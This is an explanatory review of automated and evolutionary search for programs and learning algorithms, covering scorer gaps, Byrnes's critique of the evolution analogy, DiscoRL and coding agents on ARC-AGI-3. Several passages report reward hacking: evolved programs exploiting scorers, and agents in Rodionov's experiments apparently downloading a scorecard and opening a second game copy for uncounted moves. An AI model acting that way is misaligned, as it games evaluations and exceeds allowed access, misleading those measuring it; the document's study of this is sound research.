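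To find out how much of a result came from new structure, Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of runs and changed only their constants. If *s* is a program's structure, θ is its list of constants and *f* is the score, the gap that tuning can't close is

$$\Delta(s) = f_{\text{evo}} - \max_{\theta} f(s(\theta))$$

where *f*ₑᵥₒ is the best score that the whole evolutionary run reached. A language model picked out the constants, typically six of them. An optimiser then tried 24 settings, using the earlier scores to choose later ones.

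Tuning the constants improved 22 of the 36 programs tested. Of the 15 programs compared with the final result of the full run, 13 equalled or beat it after tuning alone. On one problem about spreading points out in a triangle, the full run reached 0.521 and the tuned program reached 0.886. On these mathematical tasks, the later rounds of search therefore seem to have been mostly an inefficient way to tune constants. This doesn't show that tuning could have replaced the whole search, because the earlier rounds had already produced the programs' structures.

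In the programming contests, the agents could see their scores on public tests but not on the private tests that decide a contest. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored 30 cases on the private tests. In nine, the program improved on the public tests but got worse on the private ones, nine improved on both, and twelve showed no change on the private tests. Most of the losses were small, but in one contest a system called ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 rating points while OpenEvolve gained 1,606. Private scores can fall without any program tampering with the tests, because selecting hundreds of times on the same public cases can favour changes that help only on those cases.

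### What the scorer leaves out

Evolutionary search needs a scorer but no explanation of why a solution works, so it can find both designs that engineers might not consider and ways to exploit the scorer. Thompson's search could use stray coupling between cells because his scorer measured only the output voltage. GenProg could delete the answer files because its scorer measured only the difference between two outputs. Each search broke an assumption that a human engineer would have made, but only GenProg broke one that the engineer needed to hold.

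Exploits can also be much easier to find than real solutions. Suppose one random candidate in a million exploits a bug and gets a perfect score, while one in a billion really solves the problem. A random search that stops at the first perfect score will then end with an exploit 99.9% of the time. The same imbalance can affect evolution, even though it isn't a random search. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected this to take many generations, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. These solutions applied a force too large for the simulator to store, so the simulator sometimes recorded it as zero.

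This risk is low when the scorer can check everything that matters. In an 11 by 21 grid, there are 219,450 ways to choose three rows and three columns, and a computer can check them all in moments. The grid is valid if no choice has ones in all nine cells where its rows and columns meet, regardless of how the program found the grid or whether anyone understands the program. Mathematical constructions are therefore a favourable case for search, though their scorers can still have gaps. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit evaluators that checked a condition, such as a function never being negative, only at a limited set of points.

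In most engineering, nobody can write down everything that matters. Lehman and colleagues mention an evolved lens system that met every formal requirement and outperformed two earlier designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Any optician would have ruled this out, but nobody had thought to include a thickness limit in the scoring.

Designers therefore often have to put into the scorer the understanding that search saves them from putting into the solution. Thompson's earlier attempts failed because he scored only whether the output was above or below a threshold, which gave no credit for small improvements. He also had to adjust the score so that circuits that just copied their input would get nothing. Bhan and colleagues gave partial credit to grids that broke the rules only a little, and told the language model not to rely on pure random search. Supplying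 knowledge this way can still take less work, since it is usually easier to say what an antenna must do than to draw one.

Testing under conditions that weren't part of the search is a good defence, and the private contest tests served this purpose. But if developers keep revising a search until it does well on the private tests, those tests become part of the scorer too.

### How much structure search can add

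In an online discussion about when human-level AI might arrive, two participants disagreed about how much search can do without understanding. One argued that training neural networks, like evolution, has produced rich structure out of proportion to the understanding people put into it. The other agreed about evolution but doubted that machine learning had done the same. He thought networks trained on examples stay fairly close to their data, and that AlphaZero's network, which learned without human games, probably has a narrow structure that wouldn't represent most interesting mathematical ideas.

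The sceptic had also compared making a mind to building a self-copying organism from scratch, without using the DNA of existing life. The first participant objected that AI developers, unlike the builders of such an organism, can draw on training data. The sceptic accepted that difference but replied that developers can't get what they need to know directly from the data. In the sceptic's view, learning to build a mind from it would be like working out the inside of a metal-casting machine from changes in commodity prices, which might be possible in theory but isn't a good method.

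Thompson's circuit supports the first participant, because it evolved from random bits to use physical effects that its designer hadn't planned for and couldn't identify. But 32 cells is very little structure compared with a mind. The coding agents' results are far more impressive, but they fit the sceptic's view better than they may seem to, because the agents' language models learned from human code and mathematics, experts wrote the advice and the scorers, and many of the solutions turned out to be standard ideas in new combinations. Neither participant claimed to know how powerful a learning process must be to produce a mind, though the first thought that results so far pointed to less power than he would have guessed.

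## Whether search can design the learning algorithm itself

In nearly every agent described so far, people designed the learning algorithm and search determined only what it learned. Clune expects search to design the algorithm too. Byrnes argued in 2021 that people are unlikely to build a general agent this way. Several teams have since tried using search to design learning algorithms on a smaller scale.

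### Three conditions for copying evolution

Training a program to play Pac-Man involves two algorithms. The inner algorithm is the trained network, which takes the screen as input and outputs moves. The outer algorithm, which usually includes gradient descent, edits the inner one so that it plays better. Similarly, natural selection is an outer algorithm that edits the brain's inner algorithm through the genome. Some people who think about AI safety conclude that developers will reach general AI the way evolution reached intelligence, by running an outer search until it produces an intelligent inner algorithm.

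In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes says that this analogy holds only if three conditions are all met:

1. People write and run an outer algorithm that automatically searches for an inner one.
2. The outer algorithm does most of the real design work. The inner algorithm might rely on tree search, for example, without its programmers having any idea that it does.
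3. The inner algorithm is an intelligent agent by itself. A person can answer a hard question without first having descendants who are better at it, and the agent must likewise manage without the outer algorithm.

Byrnes would accept any two of these. If the outer algorithm only adjusts a learning rate or the number of layers, people still did most of the design. If the outer algorithm has to keep running while the agent thinks, the inner algorithm is only part of the agent. He considers both arrangements plausible and the second likely.

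He prefers to compare the genome with source code:

| Human intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
|---|---|
| The genome | The code that people wrote for training and running the agent |
| Learning within a lifetime | Training the agent |
| How an adult thinks and acts | The trained agent |

The table omits evolution because in machine learning, engineers design the learning algorithm. One commenter proposed adding a row for it, comparing genomes that compete over millions of generations with code libraries that compete over thousands of days for users and researchers' attention. That is a fair description of how machine learning develops, except that programmers usually change code for a reason, while mutations are random.

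Byrnes also appealed to history. Engineers who wanted a machine with flapping wings studied birds and aerodynamics, then formed and tested hypotheses, rather than breeding thousands of designs. As far as he knew, people had also invented every well-known learning algorithm. Another commenter replied that machine learning is unlike other fields because its successes already depend on enormous automated searches, so its later successes might too. Byrnes agreed that historical comparisons have limits.

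### What search is good for

Byrnes's general rule is that search suits algorithms that take little compute to run and are extremely complicated. An image classifier fits because a computer can run it thousands of times a second, and it has to capture details, such as the shapes and colours of trucks, that nobody could write down. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may occupy a supercomputer for weeks but works by simple principles, such as following a gradient or predicting that past patterns will recur. People should therefore design the learning algorithms and let those algorithms produce the classifiers.

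The first half of this rule is hard to dispute, since a candidate that takes more compute to test allows fewer trials. The second half is weaker. The learners we know are simple, but people wrote them, and people can only write learners that are simple enough to think of, so a better learner might be much messier.

The size of the genome limits how complicated the brain's learning algorithm can be. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, and much of it has nothing to do with learning. Byrnes guessed that specifying how regions of the cortex connect might take only hundreds or low thousands of bits, although he said he didn't really know.

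### One lifetime per trial

The search method closest to evolution would train a learner from scratch until it was competent, score it, edit its learning algorithm, and start over. A human brain needs years to build up common sense. Byrnes thought an early artificial learner would need at least weeks or months, and wouldn't have been surprised if it took more than a year.

Suppose each candidate needs three months, and a company tests 100 variants at once and keeps the best. Picking one out of 100 supplies at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information. If the company keeps going for a time *T*, with *N* variants per round and a lifetime of τ for each, selection supplies at most

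$$\frac{T}{\tau}\,\log_2 N$$

bits. In ten years that makes 40 rounds and about 270 bits, which is enough to store 33 characters of ordinary text. The lifetime of a candidate makes an enormous difference:

| Time each candidate needs | Rounds in ten years | Most that selection can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Three months | 40 | 270 bits |
| One day | 3,650 | 24,000 bits (3 kilobytes) |
| One minute | 5.3 million | 35 million bits (4.4 megabytes) |

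Buying enough computers to run a million variants per round instead of 100 costs the company 10,000 times as much, but raises the total over its ten years only from about 270 bits to about 800.

Byrnes says the search would provide "only dozens of bits" of information, which is about right for a company that tests one candidate at a time and either keeps or rejects it. That is enough to tune a few settings of a learning algorithm that people designed, but not to invent one. He also doubts that any team would just wait for the search to finish. Its programmers would do ordinary engineering by studying each result, guessing what went wrong and running small tests.

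The calculation assumes that the search varies candidates blindly and uses only the identity of the winner. A search that used the full ranking of the 100 variants could get up to 525 bits from each round. A gradient shows which way to change every parameter, and a language model can use prior knowledge to propose variants. The argument is therefore strong against a literal copy of natural selection but much weaker against the searches researchers have since run.

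### Starting with some knowledge

A company could save time by keeping what the agent has learned whenever the learning algorithm changes. But people would then have to design a separate component to store that knowledge in a format every version of the algorithm could use. Byrnes thinks this would determine so much of how the agent works that the search would again only be adjusting settings. He says the same about an agent whose initial knowledge people write by hand.

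The outer algorithm could instead produce an agent that already knows a great deal and can keep learning without help. Byrnes considers this the analogy's best chance, but he sees two difficulties. The first is that the more an agent already knows, the less pressure there is on it to become a good learner. If the training task is to read a biology textbook and answer questions about it, an agent can succeed either by learning from the book or by knowing biology beforehand. Evolution didn't have this problem because the genome is too small to store that much knowledge, so each child has to learn. The second difficulty is that the central problem has to be solved twice. People must write an outer algorithm that can build up an understanding of the world, and that algorithm must then find a second, quite different one that can do the same.

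He expects developers to take the easier course and leave the outer algorithm running, so that the agent updates its weights as it works. People learn this way too. Someone who thinks about a question for ten minutes spends the last five building on what she worked out in the first five.

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, complicates Byrnes's argument because gradient descent found the procedure by which the model learns from examples in its prompt. Byrnes conceded that an automated search had produced a learning algorithm of a sort, but he didn't think it was the right sort for general intelligence, because GPT-3 can't keep building new ideas on top of other new ideas without changing its weights.

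One commenter objected that GPT-3 can read a 1,000-word article and then answer questions about it, which seems to meet Byrnes's own description of a learning algorithm. The commenter added that if Byrnes counts only algorithms that people understand, it is not surprising that people designed all of them. Another suggested that an agent could learn linear algebra by writing to an external memory, without changing its weights. Byrnes replied that someone who takes a job repairing bicycles soon knows thousands of connected facts, such as how a loose chain looks and how it feels to the rider. He argued that a brain stores these facts so that the right one comes up at the right moment, whereas notes become harder to use as they accumulate. A third participant found it odd that an agent might store its English in its weights and its French in its notes.

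Byrnes and his critics eventually narrowed their disagreement to whether an agent could be as capable as a person without changing its own weights after training. Agents built on language models now do a lot of useful work by keeping notes and scripts in files. This favours the critics more than Byrnes expected in 2021, but it doesn't show that notes can replace years of learning.

### Early searches for a learner

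In the sharpest comment, a reader accused Byrnes of ignoring research on evolving learning algorithms, including AutoML-Zero. In that project, Esteban Real and colleagues at Google (2020) evolved complete learning programs. Each program had one part that set up its memory, one that made predictions and one that learned from the right answers. All three began empty, and mutations inserted or changed simple mathematical operations. On small image-classification tasks, the search found a two-layer neural network that learned by gradient descent, then added refinements such as averaging the weights over time.

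This is good evidence that blind variation can find a learner, although the methods it found were already known. It is also consistent with the argument about lifetimes, because the tasks were so small that a single processor core could test thousands of candidates per second.

The same commenter cited work by John Co-Reyes and colleagues (2021), whose search produced temporal-difference learning, the principle behind Q-learning. Byrnes replied that they had searched only for the loss function, the formula for what the agent tries to reduce. By his count, the formula contained at most 104 bits, while the rest of the agent would take thousands of lines of human-written code. The researchers had also deliberately chosen a search space that included known algorithms. Byrnes allowed that general AI might be only a few such searches away, but he doubted it.

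*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes a search for a whole update rule, which tells an agent both what to predict and how to learn from its predictions. The resulting rule, Learned Policy Gradient, used its own alternative to value estimates. Although the rule was trained only on toy problems, agents that used it made some progress on Atari games. It still fell well short of the best rules that people had written.

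### A discovered rule that competes with human ones

Five years later, much the same group at Google DeepMind closed that gap. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for an article in *Nature*, describes DiscoRL, a reinforcement learning rule found by an automated search.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, people decide what an agent should predict, such as the value of each action, and write the loss function that improves those predictions. In DiscoRL, the agent also produces some outputs with no assigned meaning, and a second network, the meta-network, receives the agent's predictions and rewards and determines the loss. The meta-network starts with random weights, so the agents' first updates are more or less random. Many agents then play different games using the same meta-network, and the system adjusts that network to improve their performance.

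If θ stands for an agent's parameters, η for the meta-network's, and *J* for how well the agent performs, a simplified version is

$$\theta' = \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_\eta(\theta), \qquad \eta \leftarrow \eta + \beta\,\nabla_\eta J(\theta')$$

where α and β are step sizes. The first equation is the agent learning under the current rule. The second changes the rule according to how that learning turned out, using what researchers call a meta-gradient.

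Suppose an agent has one parameter, θ, which starts at 0, and its performance is *J* = −(θ − 3)², which is highest when θ is 3. The learning rule also has one number, η, the amount it adds to θ at each step. If η is 0.5, the first step moves θ to 0.5. Performance there increases with η at a rate of 5, so the search increases η. This improves the rule after one learning step, without waiting for the agent to finish learning.

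DiscoRL gets around the limit on lifetimes because its meta-gradient draws on what happens during each lifetime, not just the final score. *GREMLIN* (2026), a smaller project that follows the same discovery procedure, reports that finding the best rule from the Atari games took about 600 million steps per game, or 34.2 billion over all 57. DiscoRL's agents lived for up to 200 million steps, so the search used the equivalent of three of the longest lifetimes per game, or 171 in total. The final scores of 171 agents could not have specified a neural network.

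People still chose the games, the agents' networks and the kinds of output, and they wrote the gradient descent that applies the loss and the method for calculating the meta-gradient. But they left the learning rule to search, and researchers in this field had spent decades designing such rules. Oh and colleagues had to study the finished rule to learn what its unlabelled predictions were for. Some predicted large rewards, and others predicted how uncertain the agent's policy was about to become.

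The researchers called the rule from the 57 Atari games Disco57. They tested it unchanged on ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of different games, and then used all three collections to find a second rule, Disco103. They also tested both rules on three games that neither had seen: Crafter (a simplified Minecraft), the dungeon game NetHack, and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or was competitive with the best existing methods on several of these benchmarks. It improved as they added more varied games to the search, and it also worked for agents with far more parameters than those in the search.

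Later tests gave more mixed results. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) compares agents that use the full rule with agents that lack its auxiliary part in Catch, a simple grid game. On an 8 × 8 grid, agents without that part adapted slightly faster after the researchers moved the reward. On a 16 × 16 grid, their final normalised score was 0.76 lower, even when the game had not changed. The harm from removing part of a discovered rule can therefore go unnoticed in an easy test.

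Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, tested the learning rule Disco103 in teams where the other agent was also learning, a situation absent from its discovery. In a short navigation task, the teams improved a lot, but the Disco103 agent became slightly worse at working with its partner's original, untrained version. With eight times as much training, it overtook MAPPO, a standard human-designed method for teams. In the cooking game Overcooked, Disco103 averaged 10 points with unfamiliar partners, while MAPPO averaged 3 with unfamiliar partners and 18.5 with the partner it had trained with. The rule therefore works outside the conditions in which it was discovered, but not reliably.

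DiscoRL is the best evidence against Byrnes's claim that people invent all the learning algorithms worth having. However, it used gradient-based search rather than evolution, and it covers only learning from reward. The leading language models still get most of their knowledge from a learning algorithm that people wrote, gradient descent on predicting text.

### Networks, formulas and language models as inventors

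The meta-gradient is only one way to search for a learner. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several on the same tasks. These included replacing the penalty that stops PPO from changing a policy too much at once, and replacing the optimiser, which turns gradients into parameter changes.

The black-box approach used evolution strategies to adjust the weights of a small network that served as the learning algorithm. Goldie and colleagues also trained other networks to imitate the first, and searched for short formulas that did the same. They also had a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, write new versions of the algorithm as code after seeing how its earlier versions scored.

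The language model's penalty functions did worst on the games used in the search but best on new ones, probably because they stayed close to the original PPO. The model also wrote the best simple optimiser, but it failed badly at a more complicated one with a dozen or so inputs for each parameter, including how inactive the neuron that the parameter feeds into had become. Many of its attempts crashed, even though the prompt explained every input. The network tuned by evolution could use them all. Goldie and colleagues couldn't try the language model on Learned Policy Gradient, because the model needs a working algorithm to start from and they knew of no suitable one.

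The searches also differ greatly in how many candidates they test. The search that evolved Lion, an optimiser expressed as a readable formula, evaluated 30,000 candidates in a single run, even though it started from human-written optimisers. Searches with a language model usually test tens. Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once, and the language model's optimisers benefited from learning rates tuned separately for every game, so the exact rankings may not be reliable.

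The results suggest a trade-off between language models and black-box search. A language model needs little compute to find rules that people can read, but the good ones tend to be variations on existing ones. In one case, the best optimiser it found was almost identical to Adam, the standard optimiser it had started from. Black-box search can move further from human designs, but it needs far more compute and produces rules that are hard to read.

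### Who designs when a language model proposes

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that Jenny Zhang, Clune and colleagues published in 2025, consists of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The agent can modify only the program. The system keeps an archive of working versions, picks one, has it modify itself, and tests the result on programming problems.

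After 80 rounds, the system's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The archive mattered, because a version that always built on its latest agent reached only 23% on SWE-bench. Self-modification also helped, since the score reached only 39% when an agent that never changed made all the modifications.

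The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files, and generating several solutions to a problem before choosing one. A human programmer could have thought of any of them. The system improved how the language model's knowledge was used, but it didn't change the model's weights or the algorithm that had trained it.

Agents that work on learning algorithms directly can still end up adjusting settings. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates practice problems in algorithm discovery, includes instructions that an automatic system wrote for such an agent. The instructions are to start by widening the network, described as the "most reliable improvement", and also to tune the learning rate. This is only one of four such prompts, but its advice is very close to what Byrnes predicted an outer search would do.

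In these systems, choosing the best of 100 programs supplies at most 6.6 bits of information about the design. A program of a few hundred lines contains thousands of bits, and nearly all of them come from what the language model learned from human code. If the model does most of the designing, the evolutionary loop around it should matter less as models improve.

Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared 30 fixed search strategies with equal budgets. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) reports that none was reliably better than a simple baseline across models and problems, and that the full version of OpenEvolve came last. Farahbakhsh and colleagues find it ironic that systems meant to surpass human design rely on a search procedure that people fixed in advance.

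Their own system leaves that procedure to a coding agent. The agent can look up any earlier attempt in a database, run experiments, and decide what to try next and when to submit a program for scoring. If it gets stuck, it records what it learned and stops, and a new agent takes over without the old one's reasoning. On eleven mathematical and computing problems, the system matched or beat every other system that used the same language model. Its programs would also have come first in seven past programming contests. The developers reported these results themselves. The agent's freedom is also limited, because people built the database, the scorer and the messages that keep it on course.

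Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticEvolve*, kept the evolutionary loop and tested the effect of letting agents run experiments within it. One task was to write a rule for packing items into bins as they arrive, without knowing what comes next. The agents couldn't see the items used for scoring, but they could generate similar ones and try out their rules before submitting them. With each of three language models, these agents wrote better rules than both OpenEvolve and agents that couldn't experiment. They also needed far fewer scored attempts to match OpenEvolve's final quality. The agents worked inside the same loop whether or not they could experiment, so the study doesn't show whether the loop was useful.

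An agent that forms a guess, tests it on a small example and revises its program is doing what Byrnes called the usual engineering approach. He contrasted this approach with automated search and assumed that people would carry it out. He could be right that a general agent's learning algorithm will come from deliberate design, but wrong that people will design it.

It is hard to judge how far AI companies have moved in this direction, because the figures come from the companies themselves. In a 2025 survey of 132 engineers and researchers at Anthropic, staff reported using Claude, the company's model, in about 60% of their work and estimated that it made them 50% more productive. Most said they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of their work. Google DeepMind reported the same year that AlphaEvolve had cut the training time of the company's Gemini models by 1%. Models have improved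 a great deal since then, so they can probably do more now than these figures suggest. But self-reported productivity is weak evidence, and AlphaEvolve made an existing learner train faster, which is much easier than inventing a new one.

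## Whether an explicit model helps an agent that is already capable

Agents built on language models have already learned a lot about the world from text, and they can plan, keep notes and write code. Advocates of explicit world models therefore have to show that such agents do better when required to build one. The most direct test, run in 2026 on a set of games called ARC-AGI-3, showed a smaller benefit than the experimenter had expected.

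### Games without instructions

Each ARC-AGI-3 game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and offers up to seven actions, drawn from five keys, an undo key and clicking on a square. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. The grid changes only when the player acts. A game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine rules from the earlier ones.

The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that ten members of the public tried each game, and that it considered only games that at least two of them finished the first time they saw them. The best AI model scored 0.5% when the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026.

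The score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how many actions it takes. If a middling player among the people who finished a level needed *h* actions and the agent needed *a*, the agent's score for that level is

$$\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a six-level game, for example, an agent that fails only the last level gets at most 15/21, or 71%.

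Only moves in the game count as actions. An agent can think, write programs and run simulations without limit, so the scoring rewards an agent that tests its moves in an accurate world model before making them.

The foundation published 25 games and kept 110 private. The public games are easier, and the foundation warns that scores on them are not a valid measure of progress towards general AI. One reason is that developers can adapt an agent's harness to games they have seen. The harness is the software that gives a language model its prompts, tools and memory. In an early trial, one harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game and left it at 0% on another.

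### Wrong theories of the game

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded runs to find out why leading models did so badly. In the most common failure, a model identified what an action did but didn't infer a rule about the game from it. In one game, Opus 4.7 identified within six moves that one action rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never worked out that it should rotate the container and then dip it to copy the picture in the corner. The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris and Breakout.

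Finishing a level could reinforce a model's mistaken theory of the game. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while working from the theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing things and matching shapes, but Opus stuck to a version of that theory and never recovered. GPT-5.5, by contrast, often came up with the right idea but kept considering others instead of acting on it.

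These are failures to model the game, but they don't show that agents should write their models as programs, because ARC Prize did not compare agents that did this with agents that didn't. A program can contain the teleporting theory as easily as a note can, and such a program might have fitted everything Opus saw in the first level.

### An agent that programs the game

*Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent that does write its model as a program. Sergey Rodionov, a researcher at SingularityNET, built it in May 2026 from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He gave Codex nearly empty Python files for the game's rules, for translating between the grid and the game's underlying state, and for planning. As in WorldCoder, the agent had to write a program that predicted what each action would do, check it against the record of past play,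 and use it to search for a plan. Rodionov also prompted the agent to simplify the program, for instance by replacing several special cases with one rule, because he expected simpler programs to work better on later levels. A separate tool carried out each plan one move at a time and stopped as soon as a prediction was wrong.

With GPT-5.5, the agent completed 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12%. With GPT-5.4, it completed eight and scored 41.29%.

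Some agents in earlier versions of the experiment took shortcuts. One appears to have downloaded a scorecard or similar material from the web. Another appears to have opened a second copy of the game, where it could try moves that didn't count. This would have been very effective, because a second copy of the game is a perfect world model. Rodionov blocked both shortcuts and discarded the affected results.

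The scores were well above what the same models achieved without such a harness, but it isn't clear from them which part of the harness helped. They were also erratic. On one game, GPT-5.4 scored 100% while the stronger GPT-5.5 scored only 57.8%. Rodionov suspected that an agent sometimes settles on a wrong world model too early and then spends its effort refining it.

### Four versions of the same agent

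In July, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four simpler versions of the agent:

- **Textual:** the agent must keep a written description of how the game works.
- **Executable:** it must also maintain a program that models the game and a planner, organised however it likes.
- **Simplification:** it also gets regular prompts to simplify the program.
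- **Verification:** it also gets a fixed format for the program and tools that replay past play and report mismatches. Its instructions tell it to run these tools after every change.

All four versions could write and run code, so the textual agent could solve a puzzle with a short script and then discard the script. The experiment therefore tests whether an agent benefits from having to maintain a program of the game. It can't show how an agent would perform without code.

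Rodionov ran each version with two models at two levels of reasoning effort. Each combination played each public game once, which made 400 runs. The average scores, in percent, were:

| Model and effort | Textual | Executable | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
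| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

The model and effort often mattered more than the version. The average score across the four versions rose from 34.4% in the top row to 72.5% in the bottom row. Within a row, the best and worst versions differed by 5 to 14.5 points.

Having to maintain a program lowered the score in three of the four rows, including both rows for GPT-5.5. On average across the rows, this requirement lowered the score by 1.8 points, while the simplification prompts raised it by 4 and the verification package by 4.5. Rodionov suggests that with GPT-5.5, building the simulator took effort away from solving the game.

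The verification agent came first in every row. If the four versions were equally good, this would happen by chance about once in 256 tries. But the verification agent used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many tokens as the textual agent, weighted by price.

With only one run per game, the size of each gap is uncertain. In the bottom row, the verification agent scored 4.76% on a game where the textual agent scored 90.56%, although it did much better on that game in the other three rows. This one result reduced its average lead over the textual agent by 3.4 points, to 2.3.

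Rodionov then tested the textual and verification versions with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after updating the harness for both. At extra-high effort, the verification agent completed all 183 levels and scored 98.97%, while the textual agent missed five levels and scored 92.34%. At maximum effort, both agents completed every level, and the verification agent scored 98.77% to the textual agent's 95.97%. The textual agent took 10,111 actions, 41% fewer than the human baseline. The verification agent took 7,758 actions but used 3.4 times as many weighted tokens as the textual agent.

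Rodionov's answer to the question in his title is therefore no, at least for that model at maximum effort on the public games. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both came out after those games became public, so their training data may include descriptions of the games or solutions to them. He hid the names of the benchmark and the games from the agents, which makes such material harder to recall, but a model could still recognise a game from its grid.

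### Whether testing explains the gain

Rodionov's results suggest that a program helps mainly when the agent tests it. They can't settle this, because the verification agent also received a fixed format, templates and extra tools, and he didn't try verification without simplification. The benefit of having a program is also hard to separate in principle from the benefit of testing it. A computer can replay past moves in a program and find every wrong prediction, but it can't do this with a paragraph of prose. Making a model explicit may be valuable partly because it allows automatic testing.

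Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, removed parts of a similar agent one at a time. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games that took people the most actions. The full agent scored 72.9%. Its score fell to 62.3% without the tool that checked the program against past play, to 59.2% without the planning tools, and to 58.8% when prose replaced the program. It fell furthest, to 52.4%, when the agent kept the program but no longer stopped at the first wrong prediction during play.

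An agent that followed an unchecked program did worse than one that had only prose. In one game, the agent with the program assumed that it could reuse refuelling stations. It kept following its plan for 42 moves after the program's first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this agent's moves came after a prediction in the same plan had failed.

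The program also helped in ways that had little to do with testing. One level required fitting pieces together so that their connectors met without the pieces overlapping. The agent with a program listed the possible arrangements and finished in 279 actions. The agent with prose kept going back over the rules and took 1,219.

More testing isn't always better, though. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) compared four ways of managing a model on all 25 public games, again with Opus 4.8 and one run per game. The last column shows how often the model's prediction before a move was correct for every square it covered.

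| How the agent managed its model | Score | Exact predictions |
|---|---|---|
| No executable model | 79.07% | none |
| The agent wrote one when it chose to | 85.36% | 13.9% |
| The agent could ask a helper to build or repair one | 88.49% | 16.2% |
| The helper repaired it automatically after failed tests | 83.07% | 88.1% |

Automatic repair made the model's predictions far more accurate, but the agent played worse than when it decided for itself whether to ask for help. A model can fail a test of its predictions because of a detail such as a counter at the edge of the screen, and still be right about everything that affects the next move. It can also predict every movement correctly without identifying the goal.

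Five of the games with automatic repair also ended because the agent had used up its allowance of calls to the language model. With automatic repair, the world model was working before only 52% of moves, compared with 83.5% when the agent asked for help. The difference in score between these two versions is small enough that a different selection of games could have reversed it. The 9.4-point advantage of asking for help over having no world model is more reliable, and it added little to the cost. The estimated bill for all 25 games was $5,780 when the agent asked for help and $5,660 when it had no world model.

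Replay also leaves the problem of WorldCoder's locked doors, since, as *OPINE-World* (2026) acknowledges, it guarantees nothing about objects the agent has never visited.

### What memory can do instead

An explicit model also gives an agent a lasting record of what it has worked out. Much of the model's benefit could come from this record, which an agent can keep in other ways.

The official ARC-AGI-3 harness originally discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of the history once it became too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports the results of keeping the reasoning and summarising old history instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% and it produced a sixth as many tokens, although nobody had asked it to build a world model.

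The effect was similarly large on private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, reports that OpenAI's newest model scored at most 62.7% with the standard harness, which lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. With a harness that preserves its hidden reasoning and summarises long conversations, Astra's best score was 99.9%. It scored 96.7% with this second harness at the lowest reasoning setting, so memory mattered more than reasoning effort. At maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

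This is the strongest evidence that a capable agent doesn't need anyone to give it an explicit model. Neither harness told Astra to write a program. The games were private, but models receive them through an outside company's servers, so there is a small risk of leaks.

Astra still made explicit models of a kind. It invented a shorthand for each game in its notes. For example, "retract10 to2" meant shortening the mechanism of colour 10 to length 2. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added others for combat and moving patrols, and wrote a script to check its predictions against what it saw. Rodionov had to instruct his agents to do these things. ARC Prize didn't measure how much the notes or programs contributed to the scores, so they might be a result of understanding the game rather than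 the cause of it.

Some gains credited to explicit models also seem to come partly from differences between harnesses. Zeng and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort scored 62.3% in plain Codex and 96.7% with their own system. Rodionov's textual agent used the same model and effort inside Codex and scored 95.97% without having to maintain a program. The comparison is rough because the two set-ups differ in their prompts and other details, but it suggests that a better harness can produce most of the 34-point gain without an executable world model.

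### Whether better agents need it less

If agents increasingly build models when they need them, requiring them to build one should help less as they improve. Rodionov's scores fit this only partly. The verification agent's lead over the textual agent fell from 6.8 points to 2.3 when GPT-5.5 used more effort, and from 6.6 to 2.8 when GPT-5.6 Sol did. With GPT-5.4, more effort widened the lead from 5 points to 13. The lead may be greatest for agents of middling ability, because weaker agents may be unable to build a program good enough to benefit from testing it, and stronger ones may do well without one. Six comparisons are too few to establish this.

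Zeng and colleagues found a clearer decline on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. They gave GPT-6 Astra either a basic harness or their own, which has the agent write and test programs. Out of 21 games, Astra won:

| Reasoning effort | Basic harness | With programs |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 11 | 19 |
| High | 16 | 20 |
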